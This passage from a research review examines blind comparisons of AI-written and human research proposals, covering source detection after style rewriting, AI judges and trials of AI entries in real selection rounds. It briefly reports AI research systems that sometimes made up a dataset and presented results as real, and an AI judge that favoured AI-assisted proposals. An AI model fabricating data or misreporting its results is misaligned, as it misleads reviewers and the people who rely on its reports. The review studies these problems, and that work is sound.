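Random guessing would score 50%, and always choosing the more common answer would score 51.4%. On the unified text, the untrained Qwen got 12 fewer answers right, GPT-4.1 got five fewer, and the trained classifier got only one fewer. You would expect this if rewriting removed the clues in the style but left those in the reasoning.

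An accuracy of 66% still implies that the two kinds of proposal have a lot in common. Suppose a share *v* of each kind is indistinguishable from the other, and a classifier correctly identifies all the rest. It would be right half the time on the indistinguishable proposals, so its accuracy would be 1 − *v*/2, and 66% corresponds to an overlap of 68%. The true overlap may be smaller, because a better classifier might find differences that this one missed. If reviewers guessed as well as this classifier, about a third of any penalty they gave suspected AI proposals would show up in the comparison between the two kinds, compared with about half in the physics study.

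The 66% is imprecise. The 70 proposals came from 35 teams, each of which submitted a first draft and a revision, so they may not be independent. The 95% confidence interval would be 54% to 76% if they were all independent, and about 49% to 79% if the classifier always gave both of a team's drafts the same answer. The wider interval just includes guessing.

The training examples also differed from the students' work. They contrasted published human methods with purely AI ones, whereas students made the decisions in every team. Proposals written entirely by AI would probably be easier to spot. The classifier may also have learned to recognise specific detail rather than human reasoning, since GPT-4.1 could be more specific when it had a real, finished method to describe.

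Newer models recognise the source of a text's ideas far more reliably than older ones. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked 72 models to judge separately who wrote a text and who came up with its ideas. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o identified the source of the ideas correctly 54% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 did so 97% of the time. Style normalisation puts both human and AI ideas into AI prose. In documents of that kind, Fable 5.2 recognised 99% of the human ideas and 89% of the AI ones. The test was probably easier than one on normalised proposals would be, because some of the human texts had received only a light polish and most weren't about research plans.

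A reviewer who pastes a blinded proposal into a current model may therefore learn its source within seconds. Banning reviewers from using AI tools, as the Stanford team did, now also protects the blinding and may keep the writer anonymous. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous conference reviews from 2020 that had never been public, and Desai and colleagues found that rewriting human text with AI only partly prevents such identification.

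### The AI judge that preferred AI-assisted proposals

An AI judge can respond to these traces without being told the source. Chen and colleagues had human reviewers and four AI judges score the student proposals from 1 to 5, and checked one AI judge, GPT-4.1, for favouritism. GPT-4.1 gave the AI-assisted teams an average of 3.90 and the human-only teams 3.76, while the human reviewers gave both groups 3.61. The disagreement was largest on broad applicability, where GPT-4.1 scored the AI-assisted proposals 0.35 points higher than the human-only ones and the human reviewers scored them 0.16 points lower.

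GPT-4.1's preference was statistically significant (p = 0.036), but the difference between its preference and the human reviewers' was not quite significant (p = 0.059). Both tests overstate the evidence because they treat a team's two drafts as independent. The human reviewers' overall quality scores are compatible with anything from a 0.21-point disadvantage for AI-assisted proposals to a 0.29-point advantage. That range includes GPT-4.1's gap of 0.18 points, so the human reviewers may have shared its preference.

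The paper also doesn't report whether the human reviewers were blind. If they knew which teams had used AI, they could have marked those proposals down and hidden a real advantage. The AI judges' prompt contained no label, so GPT-4.1 must have been responding to the proposals themselves. Its judgments may have reflected their wording or reasoning, or just their research questions, since the two kinds of team almost never worked on the same one.

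### Wording

Several teams have measured how well a text's source can be identified after a language model rewrites it. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had produced a text. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, did the same with eight models. The study closest to a proposal reviewer's task is *The Erosion of LLM Signatures*, in which Shahriar, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2025) took the research problems from 846 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT and had language models propose solutions. They then summarised the human and AI solutions and rewrote the summaries repeatedly.

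| Task | Before paraphrasing | After one paraphrase | After the heaviest rewriting | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of five chatbots? | 97% | 91% | 58% (one-paragraph summary) | 20% |
| Which of eight models? | 81% | 72% | 56% (paraphrase without punctuation, capitals or formatting) | 12.5% |
| Human or AI research idea? | 92 | 83 | 63 (four further rewrites of the summary) | about 50 |

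The last row gives F1 scores, which take account of both missed cases and false alarms.

Paraphrasing a text once does little to hide which chatbot wrote it. Sun and colleagues' classifier was still right 89% of the time when they put each text's words in random order, so the choice of words is usually enough to identify the chatbot. This matters most for studies that compare AI systems with each other, where removing the systems' names may not hide which is which. But the classifiers learned from thousands of labelled examples, which no reviewer has, so most people will notice fewer of these traces than the classifiers do.

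Heavier rewriting hides the source of a proposal better because it removes more of the content. In Shahriar and colleagues' experiment, the source was hardest to detect after a model had rewritten the idea for non-experts, avoiding technical terms. Reviewers could not judge from such a version whether a method would work.

Rewriting can lose details it is meant to preserve. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) tested 11 commercial "humanizers", tools that rewrite AI text to get it past AI detectors. Each tool changed or dropped at least one number, name or quotation in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. An open model instructed to keep every fact did much better, preserving at least 97% of numbers and names. But a proposal can easily contain 30 numbers, and an error in one could change a sample size or a deadline.

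A rewrite can also keep every fact and still change how strongly the writer makes a claim. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues had three models edit 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student had written that "perhaps America is not ready" for such cars. Claude Haiku, told only to correct the grammar, removed the "perhaps" and added a condition about implementing the cars efficiently. Across the essays, the models' edits moved the text in a common direction, as measured by embeddings. These are numerical summaries of a text's meaning, but they also pick up style, so part of the shift may be only a change of wording.

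Such changes may be rarer in academic writing. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), annotators checked academic claims that a model had polished and agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon. They disagreed about which claims had changed, though, so a single checker, such as the first author in the Stanford study, could miss some. Organisers could have a program compare the numbers and names in the two versions, then ask each human writer to approve the rewritten text. Writers know best what they meant, and rereading their own proposal takes only a few minutes.

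### Readers who use AI often

People who write with AI every day notice more than most reviewers. Russell and colleagues gave five frequent AI users several batches of 60 articles, half of them AI-generated. In one batch, the AI articles had been paraphrased. In another, OpenAI's o1-pro model had written them with a guide telling it to avoid the clues the readers had listed. The readers' majority vote was right about every article in both batches.

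Individual readers were less reliable. One of the five recognised none of the 30 disguised o1-pro articles, and another mislabelled seven of the 30 human articles in that batch as AI. Four people who rarely or never used language models for writing did little better than guessing on an undisguised batch. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* lists a 2026 study in which eight spine surgery faculty members and fellows also couldn't tell AI-written personal statements from human ones.

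Paraphrasing may have made the AI articles more obvious. The frequent users mentioned typical AI vocabulary in 88% of their explanations for paraphrased articles, compared with 70% for unparaphrased articles by the same model. This fits an earlier finding in *A Ship of Theseus* (2023) that paraphrasing a text with a language model shifts it towards that model's style.

However, Russell and colleagues disguised only the AI articles, while style normalisation rewrites both human and AI texts. Typical AI vocabulary, the clue these readers mentioned most often (in 53% of explanations), would then appear in every proposal and no longer help identify the AI ones. The readers would have to rely more on clues such as originality, which they mentioned in 24%. Their near-perfect record therefore doesn't show that they could identify the AI proposals in a well-normalised set.

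In the Stanford team's small guessing test, judges scored 50%, which suggests that normalisation can hide a proposal's source from human reviewers. The test is worth repeating with judges who use language models daily. Organisers could also ask reviewers how often they write with AI and report the source-guess results separately for frequent users. Excluding frequent users would be a mistake in many fields, because they may also know the most about the subject.

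### Structure

Two texts can build their arguments differently even when their wording is similar. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?*, a student correctly classified 108 of 120 introductions as human- or AI-written. The student gave the argument's structure as a reason for 118 of the decisions and writing style for only 15. An unprepared reviewer would probably do worse, because the student had received a guide to how introductions work and a summary of how the AI-written ones differed.

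The study divided introductions into ten possible steps, such as claiming that the topic matters or pointing out a gap in earlier work. Human authors used 5.3 of them on average, and the AI models used between 6.1 and 7.4. The models tended to include every part of the standard argument, while people often left some out. Human authors sometimes opened by presenting the new study, but none of the 608 AI introductions did.

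A shared template removes much of this difference by requiring the same sections in the same order, but only if human writers follow it too. When the researchers gave the definitions of the steps only to the AI models, the models' introductions became more uniform. The student then recognised all 30 of Claude's, compared with 24 of the 30 it wrote without the definitions. A template also doesn't fix the order of points within each section, and reviewers in the physics study recognised most of the AI plans even though every plan had the same headings.

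Templates mainly disadvantage human writers. A writer may leave out the usual paragraph on why a topic matters because they think every reader already knows, and use the space to explain a difficult step in the method. If the template requires that paragraph, the proposal gets longer or the difficult step gets less room. Organisers can reduce this problem by requiring only the sections that reviewers need for scoring and letting writers leave the others blank, though blank sections may themselves suggest a human writer.

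### Choice of content

The hardest traces to remove are in the proposed research itself. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compared ideas from AI research systems with human ideas based on the same reference papers. In a close reading of 20 AI ideas, 17 combined elements of several reference papers, while none of the matching human ideas did. When GPT-6 Astra checked the full set, it found this pattern in 78% of the AI ideas. The AI systems also tended to use conventional experiments instead of designing experiments around the question.

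Human proposals can also reveal their source by continuing an earlier project. Zhong and colleagues found that human papers repeat an earlier approach or research plan many times more often than AI proposals do, partly because research groups build on their own work from previous years. An AI system usually has no earlier project. Astronomers' rules on self-citation hide the applicant's name, but reviewers can still see that the plan is the next step in a long project.

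Organisers can reduce these differences with a narrower brief that prescribes the datasets, budget and comparison methods, or that accepts only ideas that don't continue earlier work. But the first restriction stops reviewers from giving credit for a well-chosen experiment, and the second excludes the projects whose authors have the best evidence that the method works. If the study is meant to find out whether AI proposals are worth funding, these restrictions remove much of what a funder would want to know.

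It is usually better to leave these traces in and measure how much they reveal. A reviewer who marks a plan down because it merely combines two known methods is judging the idea, even if the same feature suggests an AI wrote it. The score is unfair only if the reviewer takes off further points because they suspect an AI wrote the plan. Asking for a written reason with each score makes this easier to detect, because a reviewer who writes "reads like a chatbot" instead of "too derivative" isn't criticizing the plan.

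### Repetition across a batch

Some traces appear only when a reviewer reads several proposals. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) measured how much ideas within one research area differed from each other and found 7.5% less breadth among AI ideas than among human papers. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared human ideas with those of older models, GPT-3 and GPT-4, and found the AI ideas less diverse in all five datasets.

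Repetition can appear even in small batches. In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), Claude Haiku suggested one research direction to each of 24 researchers. Two pairs of researchers received closely similar suggestions, both about measuring uncertainty in medical image analysis. A reviewer who read both suggestions in a pair might guess that a machine wrote them, and then be suspicious of anything else on the subject.

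Using several AI models broadens the range of ideas only a little. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* reports a breadth score of 0.554 for AI ideas, 0.570 between ideas from different language models, and 0.599 for human papers, so mixing models closes about a third of the gap between AI and human work. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026) found areas that AI ideas rarely reached across 66 models, and having people work with AI didn't fill them.

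Organisers can hide the repetition by showing each reviewer only one AI proposal per topic. This leaves the proposals unchanged, but it takes more reviewers, and each compares fewer proposals on the same subject. Removing near-duplicates beforehand, as the Stanford team did, needs fewer reviewers but makes the ideas more varied than the system's normal output. A funder choosing a whole set of projects is paying partly for variety, so someone should check the complete batch for repetition after the individual scores are in.

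## AI-written work entered into real selection rounds

Two teams have entered AI-written work into selection rounds that were already taking place, one for research proposals and one for finished papers. In most studies so far, organisers recruited reviewers for an experiment, and the scores did not affect whether any project went ahead. Reviewers in the two existing rounds had a real choice to make, so the results are more realistic, but they are also harder to interpret because each team entered only two or three pieces of work.

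### Two proposals for a research fellowship

Anthropic's Fellows Program is a four-month fellowship for research on making AI systems safe. Full-time researchers propose projects, and a selection process decides which ones to pitch to the fellows. In *TASTE*, a paper mainly about whether AI models can judge research proposals, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) describe entering two AI-written proposals in the first round of selection in December 2025. The selectors did not know that an AI had written any of the entries.

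The team had generated 40 proposals with a language-model system. One author read all 40 and passed three to the other two authors, who picked the final two. They put these into the program's usual format and made small changes to the style. The competing proposals came from researchers at Anthropic, the non-profit Redwood Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

One of the AI proposals ranked last and the other 37th out of 74. Nobody noticed that either was AI-written.

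Two proposals are too few to show how AI compares with people. If you drew two entries at random from the 74, their combined ranks would be this poor or worse about 13% of the time. The two were also the authors' favourites out of 40, so the trial doesn't measure typical AI output. The selectors evidently had different tastes, because they liked one of the two least of all 74 entries.

Asking the selectors to guess which entries were AI-written would have given better evidence of blinding than their silence does. They had no reason to look for such entries, and any who did wonder may have kept quiet. But if they suspected nothing, there was no label effect, and the last-place result reflects how they judged the text, or bad luck, rather than a dislike of AI.

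Baig and colleagues conclude that a modest effort, followed by human selection, can produce AI-generated proposals that researchers find comparable to human ones when they have up to 30 minutes to review them. They attribute this partly to the limits of quick review and partly to the models' real ability. The proposal ranked 37th fits their conclusion, but the one ranked last doesn't. They also base the conclusion on other feedback they received during the project. The trial is a year old, and newer models might do better.

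### A tie with human proposals

In the same paper, researchers chose between AI-written proposals and paraphrased human ones, each about 500 words long. They chose the AI proposals about half the time, but they also agreed with each other only about half the time, as would be expected if they had all chosen at random. The result therefore does not show that experts rate AI proposals as highly as human ones.

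A simple model shows why such a tie is not evidence of equal quality. Suppose that one proposal in each pair is really better, and that each reviewer picks it with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two reviewers agree if they are both right or both wrong, so their rate of agreement is:

A = p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 50% only when *p* is 50%, meaning that reviewers are no better than chance at picking the better proposal. Now let *s* be the share of pairs in which the AI proposal is really better. The AI's win rate is:

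w = s × p + (1 − s) × (1 − p)

When *p* is 50%, *w* is 50% whatever *s* is. The AI proposals would then win half the time whether they were better in every pair or worse in every pair.

Combining the two formulas shows how much of a real difference gets through:

2w − 1 = (2s − 1) × √(2A − 1)

Suppose the human proposal is really better in 80% of the pairs, so the AI should win 20% of the time. If reviewers agree with each other 68% of the time, the AI would win 32%. It would win 43% at 53% agreement and half at 50% agreement. Distinguishing a 43% win rate from an even split would take roughly 370 independent judgements, and more if the same proposals appeared in several pairs.

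The tie makes it unlikely that there was a gap obvious enough for reviewers to see in the time they had. Such a gap would have raised both their agreement and the better side's share of wins. Low agreement doesn't undermine the Stanford result in the same way, because the AI ideas there still scored clearly higher on novelty.

The model assumes that one proposal in each pair is really better. If reviewers want different things from a proposal, they can disagree half the time without anyone making a mistake. A tie would then mean that the AI and human proposals appealed to equal numbers of reviewers, but they might not be equally good for a funder with its own priorities.

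Baig and colleagues think the 50% is mostly noise and that the reviewers needed more time and a chance to discuss the proposals. They also worried that trying to match the style of the human and AI proposals had favoured the AI by limiting which human ideas would fit. Leaving out the cases they thought had helped the AI did not change the result, but this is little reassurance, because reviewers who are guessing will produce a tie either way.

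A better check would include pairs with a known answer, such as a good proposal and a copy with its main experiment removed. If reviewers can't tell those apart, a tie between AI and human proposals means very little. The paper includes a similar comparison, between proposals from an elaborate process of generating and filtering and proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote without it, and the result was again about 50%. But nobody knows whether the elaborate process produced better proposals, so this result can't show whether the reviewers missed a real difference.

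### Discussion and confidence

Organisers might get a clearer signal from the method used for the paper's main dataset. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They first worked alone, with 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. They then spent an hour discussing their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They also rated their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong.

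Two people who have just discussed a proposal will tend to agree about it, so Baig and colleagues compared each researcher only with the pair they hadn't talked to. These are the rates of agreement:

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone didn't improve overall agreement, which went from 53% to 49%. When reviewers were strongly confident before any discussion, agreement was 59%. Only discussion combined with strong confidence produced agreement clearly better than chance, at 68%. In the model above, an increase in agreement from 53% to 68% means that reviewers pick the better proposal 80% of the time instead of 62%.

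An AI model sorted 129 disagreements between researchers by cause. Disagreements are easy to settle by talking when one researcher misread the proposal (17%) or didn't know about earlier work (9%). They are harder to settle when the researchers had different expectations about things like how well a technique would work (23%) or gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty (21%). Discussion seems to do more than add a second opinion, because averaging the two partners' original scores gave only 57% agreement.

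The 68% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 58 comparisons. Even if they were all independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 55% to 79%. It is also the highest of six figures, one for each combination of confidence and stage, and the highest of several noisy figures is usually a bit too high. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58 comparisons, and that person's agreement rose only from 59% to 62%. The other six who reported strong confidence after discussion agreed with the opposing pair in 21 of 28 comparisons, or 75%. Discussion probably helps confident reviewers, but the improvement from 59% to 68% could easily be due to chance.

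Filtering by confidence also discards most of the data. The 58 comparisons are less than a fifth of the number before discussion. A researcher studying AI proposals can accept that loss, but a funder has to decide on every application, including those its reviewers are unsure about. It could instead send a proposal to another reviewer when confidence is low.

These results don't show how AI proposals compare with human ones, because the main dataset contains no human proposals and the researchers knew that an AI had written them all. The scoring scale itself referred to the source, with 1 defined as a typical idea from a language model, 3 as the level of a research fellow, and 5 as an idea worthy of a full-time safety researcher. About half of the 1,071 ratings were 3 or higher. Real fellows' proposals might have scored differently under the same conditions, so the ratings don't establish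 that the AI reached that level half the time.

Discussion could also weaken the blinding in a study that mixed AI and human proposals. One reviewer who recognised a proposal as AI-written could tell the other, and both reviewers' revised scores would then include a label effect. Organisers could ask pairs not to speculate about the source, and could keep the scores from before the discussion to check whether the AI proposals' scores fell after it.

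AI judges do not yet offer an easy way to avoid the noise in human reviewers' scores. Baig and colleagues tested them on 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model in the paper, did so 60% of the time, and the others were close to chance.

### Three papers at a machine-learning workshop

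Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, tested The AI Scientist at a later stage by submitting finished papers to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The workshop, I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB), specialised in negative and unexpected results.

| | Fellows Program | ICLR workshop |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written entries | 2 proposals, in a round of 74 | 3 finished papers, in a round of 43 |
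| Chosen from | 40 proposals | About 40 ideas, then several papers per idea |
| Human changes to the text | New format and small style edits | None |
| What reviewers knew | Nothing | That three of the 43 papers were AI-written |
| Result | 37th and last | One above the average acceptance threshold, two rejected |

One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, and its average of 6.33 put it in the top 45% of submissions. *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), an announcement by Sakana AI, the Japanese company behind the system, explains that the organisers skipped the final stage of review for this paper because they already knew it was AI-written. In theory, they could have rejected it at that stage, though they told the team that they would in all likelihood have accepted it. It is therefore not quite accurate to describe the paper as accepted,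 as news reports and the team itself often do.

The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If each of the three AI papers had a 70% chance of acceptance, there would be about a 22% chance that at most one got in. One acceptance in three is therefore compatible with the AI papers being as good as the average submission or much worse. The 95% confidence interval for the system's true acceptance rate runs from about 1% to 91%.

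People also had a large part in choosing the papers. According to the technical report *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), the team picked three of the system's roughly 40 ideas, had it carry out each one several times, and submitted the best manuscript for each idea. Lu and colleagues argue that this selection only saved money, because the system would have written the same papers without it. That is true of the three papers, but without the selection reviewers would also have seen all the others, and the average score would probably have been lower. The design can show whether the system could produce at least one paper that passed review, which is what the team wanted to know, but it can't show how often the system would succeed.

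Judging a finished paper also differs from judging a proposal. The successful paper began as a short proposal for training neural networks to handle new combinations of things they had already learned. The proposal included tests on translation and on turning questions into database queries, and a comparison with other approaches. The paper reported only experiments with artificial arithmetic problems, in which the method didn't help. Reviewers of the proposal might have given it credit for tests that the system never reported and for an improvement that the method didn't produce.

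Disappointing results hurt the AI ideas in the Stanford follow-up, but such results would matter less at this workshop because it invited papers about failed methods. The workshop result therefore provides little evidence about whether a funder should have backed the idea.

### Faults that the reviewers didn't catch

The team checked the code behind the successful paper and found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data. A model can do well on such a test partly by memorizing answers, so the overlap could make the results unreliable. The paper also credited a well-known type of neural network to the wrong people. Neither of the two reviews the team published mentions either problem.

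A longer version of *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) includes those reviews and the reviewers' ratings of their own confidence. The reviewer who gave the AI-written paper a 7 was confident but misunderstood which part of the network the method acted on, which the team blamed on the paper's unclear wording. One of the reviewers who gave it a 6 chose a confidence level that, according to the form, meant they were "quite likely" not to have understood central parts of the paper. A filter for strong confidence like the one in *TASTE* would have removed at least one of the three reviews.

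Some faults of AI systems are especially hard to see in a finished text, although human papers have hidden errors too. The reviewers' task was to judge a four-page paper, not to audit its code. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) describes tests by Nihar Shah and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, in which this system and another sometimes made up a dataset and reported results as if they came from the real one. Shah recommends that journals and conferences check the code and the logs of the research process.

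Reviewers who saw the logs would know immediately that an AI had done the work. Organisers could have someone outside the panel check the logs for both human and AI papers and report only the faults to the panel. The code may also contain signs of who or what wrote it, so giving reviewers a summary is safer than giving them the files.

### Permission from organisers and consent from reviewers

Both trials studied people who had agreed to review, which is different from agreeing to take part in an experiment. Lu and colleagues obtained permission from the workshop organisers and ICLR's leadership, and ethics approval from the University of British Columbia. After talking to the organisers, they limited themselves to three papers to avoid overburdening reviewers.

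The organisers also told the reviewers. ICBINB's *reviewer guidelines* said that three of the 43 submissions were AI-generated and that a reviewer might receive one, though this was unlikely. Reviewers who objected could email the organisers by 11 February, more than two weeks before reviews were due, to have papers reassigned. One sentence in the technical report suggests that reviewers learned of the experiment only afterwards, but the guidelines and the rest of the report contradict it.

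The team had also agreed in advance to withdraw all three papers after review, whatever their scores, because researchers had not yet decided whether AI-written papers should appear alongside human ones. Withdrawal also ensured that no AI paper took a human's place on the programme. The team asked the three reviewers of the successful paper for permission to publish their reviews. Two agreed and the third didn't reply. The team then presented *The AI Scientist-v2* at the same workshop, where reviewers could hear about the outcome.

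Other companies have entered AI-written papers with fewer published safeguards. Undark reports that Autoscience Institute submitted four papers to a conference in April 2025, written by its AI system Carl with varying amounts of human help. The conference accepted three, and the reviewers did not know that an AI had written them. Undark doesn't report whether the company asked the organisers first, but the organisers' permission would not have amounted to the reviewers' consent.

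A second company, Intology, had papers by its system Zochi accepted at ICLR workshops. CSPaper's *AI-authored papers* (2025), a forum post and so a weak source, quotes the company as discussing with the organisers "whether and how" to present them. This discussion came after acceptance, which suggests that the two sides hadn't settled the matter beforehand. Lu and colleagues settled the same question before anyone read their papers, by agreeing to withdraw them.

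The Fellows Program trial falls between these cases. Two of the three authors work at Anthropic, so someone in charge of the program may well have agreed to it. But the selectors didn't know about it, and the paper's ethics statement covers only the researchers who were paid to rate proposals. The trial probably did little harm, since the AI entries made up less than 3% of the round and neither ranked high. The authors don't report what they would have done if one had come near the top. Researchers should plan for that before the round starts, because an AI entry could displace a proposal by someone who had hoped to run the project.

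Reviewers' consent matters more as AI-written papers get cheaper. Jeff Clune, the senior researcher on the AI Scientist study, told Scientific American that a paper cost about $140 and took the system up to 15 hours. Reviewing a paper still takes people's time, which most reviewers give to help colleagues. A company that submits papers to test its product uses that time for its own purposes.

### Should organisers warn the reviewers?

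Complete secrecy shows most directly how AI-written proposals would fare in an ordinary round, because reviewers who suspect nothing judge as they normally do.

A warning may reduce accuracy less than one might expect, especially when there are few AI entries. In the physics study, reviewers guessed "AI" for 79% of the AI plans and 28% of the human ones. If the workshop's reviewers were equally good at spotting AI papers, a paper they thought was AI-written would have only about a 17% chance of being so, because only three of the 43 papers were. A sensible reviewer would therefore hesitate to mark a paper down for looking AI-written.

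Reviewers don't always reason this carefully, and a general warning that some submissions may be AI-written could make some reviewers suspicious of everything. The best available evidence is Zhang and Gosline's experiment with adverts, in which partly informed raters scored the human experts' texts only slightly lower than blind raters did. A workshop reviewer might react more strongly, but there is no sign that such a warning ruins a comparison.

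The opt-out could be a bigger problem. Reviewers who dislike AI are the most likely to opt out of reviewing AI papers, so those papers get friendlier reviewers than the human papers do. Those who opt out also learn that none of the papers they review are part of the experiment. Lu and colleagues don't report how many reviewers opted out. If nobody did, there is no problem, so organisers should publish the number. They could also excuse these reviewers from the whole round, which would keep the two groups of reviewers the same but leave fewer people to review.

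Secret experiments also become harder to repeat. Once reviewers learn that someone has entered AI papers into a round without telling anyone, they have reason to suspect every later submission. The next secret experiment then has suspicious reviewers who still haven't agreed to take part. Some venues have also ruled out secret submissions. ICLR, for example, now requires authors to disclose their use of AI.

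For most trials in real selection rounds, a warning like ICBINB's is the better choice. It makes the trial slightly less realistic, but it lets the reviewers, who are doing the organisers a favour, decide whether to take part. Where even a small change in reviewers' behaviour would spoil the result, organisers could instead ask reviewers, when they join a panel, to agree that some rounds over the next year or two may include AI-written proposals, without telling them which rounds. Most reviewers will probably have stopped thinking about it by the time such a round arrives, and the organisers can tell them the details afterwards.

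## Blind judging of design and product proposals

Companies and cities choose between designs before anyone builds them, much as funders choose between research proposals. Designs are in some ways easier to judge, because the people who would use the result can say whether they want it, and a computer can sometimes test whether it would work. But many designs are pictures, which can reveal their source in ways that text can't.

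Three 2023 comparisons of human and AI work are still useful for their methods, though the AI systems they tested are now old. For *The Crowdless Future?*, Boussioux, Lane and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest for business ideas on the circular economy, in which companies reuse materials instead of throwing them away, and compared the entries with GPT-4's ideas. *Ideas Are Dimes A Dozen* (Girotra, Meincke and colleagues, 2023) compared students' ideas for new products with GPT-4's, and *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* extends that work. For *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) asked designers to choose between human and AI plans for two communities in Beijing.

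| | Business ideas | Product ideas | Community plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| What judges saw | A problem and a proposed solution | A description of about 60 to 70 words | Pairs of colour-coded maps |
| Human proposals | 54 | 200 | 10 |
| AI proposals | 180 | 200 | 10 |
| Judges | 300 people with some interest and experience | About 200 possible customers | 100 trained designers |
| What made the format equal | The same two-part layout | The same brief and similar lengths | The same map style and legend |
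| Source-guess test | None | None reported | None reported |
| Result for AI | Higher value, lower novelty | Higher purchase intent, lower novelty | About 59% of the votes |

Without source-guess tests, nobody knows how often these judges recognised the AI's work.

### Business ideas from a public contest

The judges in Boussioux and colleagues' study had no reason to suspect that AI had written any of the ideas. The consent form described a study of how people evaluate "crowdsourced solutions", although GPT-4 had written ten of the 13 ideas that each judge read. This prevents beliefs about AI authorship from affecting the scores about as well as any method can, but it misled the judges. The researchers could still have asked the judges to guess the source of the ideas on the last page of the survey.

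The blinding did less to equalise the quality of the writing. The contest drew entrants from around the world, and the organisers had GPT-4 rewrite the human entries in "good English" for a separate analysis of the text, but the judges apparently read the originals. Clumsy writing can make a business idea seem less valuable, even to someone who never thinks about AI. Length seems to have mattered little, since adjusting for word count hardly changed the results.

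On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4's ideas averaged 3.52 for value (environmental and financial value combined), compared with 3.35 for the human ideas. For novelty, they averaged 3.39, compared with 3.51 for the human ideas. Both differences are highly significant in the paper's main analysis, but that analysis treats ratings of the same idea as nearly independent. When each idea is counted once, the difference in value remains significant (p < 0.001), but the difference in novelty is not (p = 0.116).

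The novelty result also depended on how the organisers used GPT-4. Half of its ideas came from separate runs of the same prompt and averaged 3.30. The other half came from one long session in which GPT-4 had to make each idea different from the previous ones. These averaged 3.47, almost the same as the human ideas.

Judges earned a $1 bonus each time their overall quality rating matched the most common one. This encourages careful reading, but it also encourages judges to guess what others will think, which could lower the ratings of unusual ideas.

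Boussioux, Lane and colleagues called GPT-4's ideas AI solutions in the 2023 version of their study, but described them as the result of collaboration between humans and AI in the version a journal published in 2024. Both descriptions are defensible because a researcher had designed the prompts, but a reader who compares studies by their labels could easily put this one in the wrong group.

### Product ideas rated by customers

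The human product ideas came from an innovation course for MBA students in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The brief was to invent a physical product for college students that could sell for $50 or less. The organisers drew 200 of the class's ideas at random. GPT-4 wrote 100 ideas from the same brief and another 100 after seeing six successful ideas from earlier classes. Nobody selected the best ideas on either side, so this comparison is more even than the one at Stanford.

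The judges were college-age Americans, the people who might buy the products. They chose one of five answers for each idea, from "definitely would not purchase" to "definitely would purchase", and the organisers converted these to probabilities from 0% to 100%. About 20 people rated each idea. The students' ideas averaged 40.4%, while GPT-4's averaged 46.4% without examples and 49.3% with them.

GPT-4 wrote 35 of the 40 highest-rated ideas, so *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* describes AI ideas as seven times more likely to reach the top 10%. This matters more to a company than the average rating, because it will develop only a few ideas. But the ratio is sensitive to small changes in the count. If eight human ideas had reached the top 40 instead of five, it would have been four to one.

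The study also tested the effect of writing style, which the Stanford team didn't do. GPT-4 rewrote all 200 student ideas in its own style, and a new group of customers rated the originals and the rewrites, with nobody seeing both versions of the same idea. Rewriting raised purchase intent by 0.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.3). GPT-4's lead was 6 to 9 points, so its writing style can explain only a small part of it.

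This result is reassuring for short descriptions by good writers. The students attended a selective university and had training in pitching, and the paper acknowledges that GPT-4's wording might still give it an advantage over less practised writers, such as some entrants in a worldwide contest. Style could also matter more in a 1,000-word proposal than in a 60-word one.

Customers rated GPT-4's ideas as slightly less novel than the students' (about 36% against 41%, on a scale where 100% is "extremely novel"). Experts in the Stanford study had rated AI ideas as more novel, but the tasks and judges were too different for one result to refute the other. Joosten and colleagues' study of packaging ideas also found AI ideas more novel, but only one expert rated them, according to *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*.

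Customers are valid judges of product ideas because their opinion is part of what makes a product succeed. No group of readers has the same standing to judge a physics proposal, because its success doesn't depend on whether they like it. But customers can only judge whether they want a product. One student proposed a high-heeled shoe with a heel that folds away for walking. A customer knows whether they would like such a shoe, but probably not whether the hinge would hold or whether anyone could make it for $50. Customers may also say they would buy a product that they wouldn't actually pay for.

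### City plans drawn as the same kind of map

Organisers can remove almost every trace of drawing style by showing proposals as maps. Zheng and colleagues' AI system places schools, hospitals, parks and other facilities on a map, and it learned by trial and error which arrangements score well. The paper's supplement shows the 20 plans from the blind test as flat maps, with one colour for each type of land use. A human planner would normally add sketches, notes and views from the street, which might persuade people. The shared map style removes this advantage, along with clues to each plan's source.

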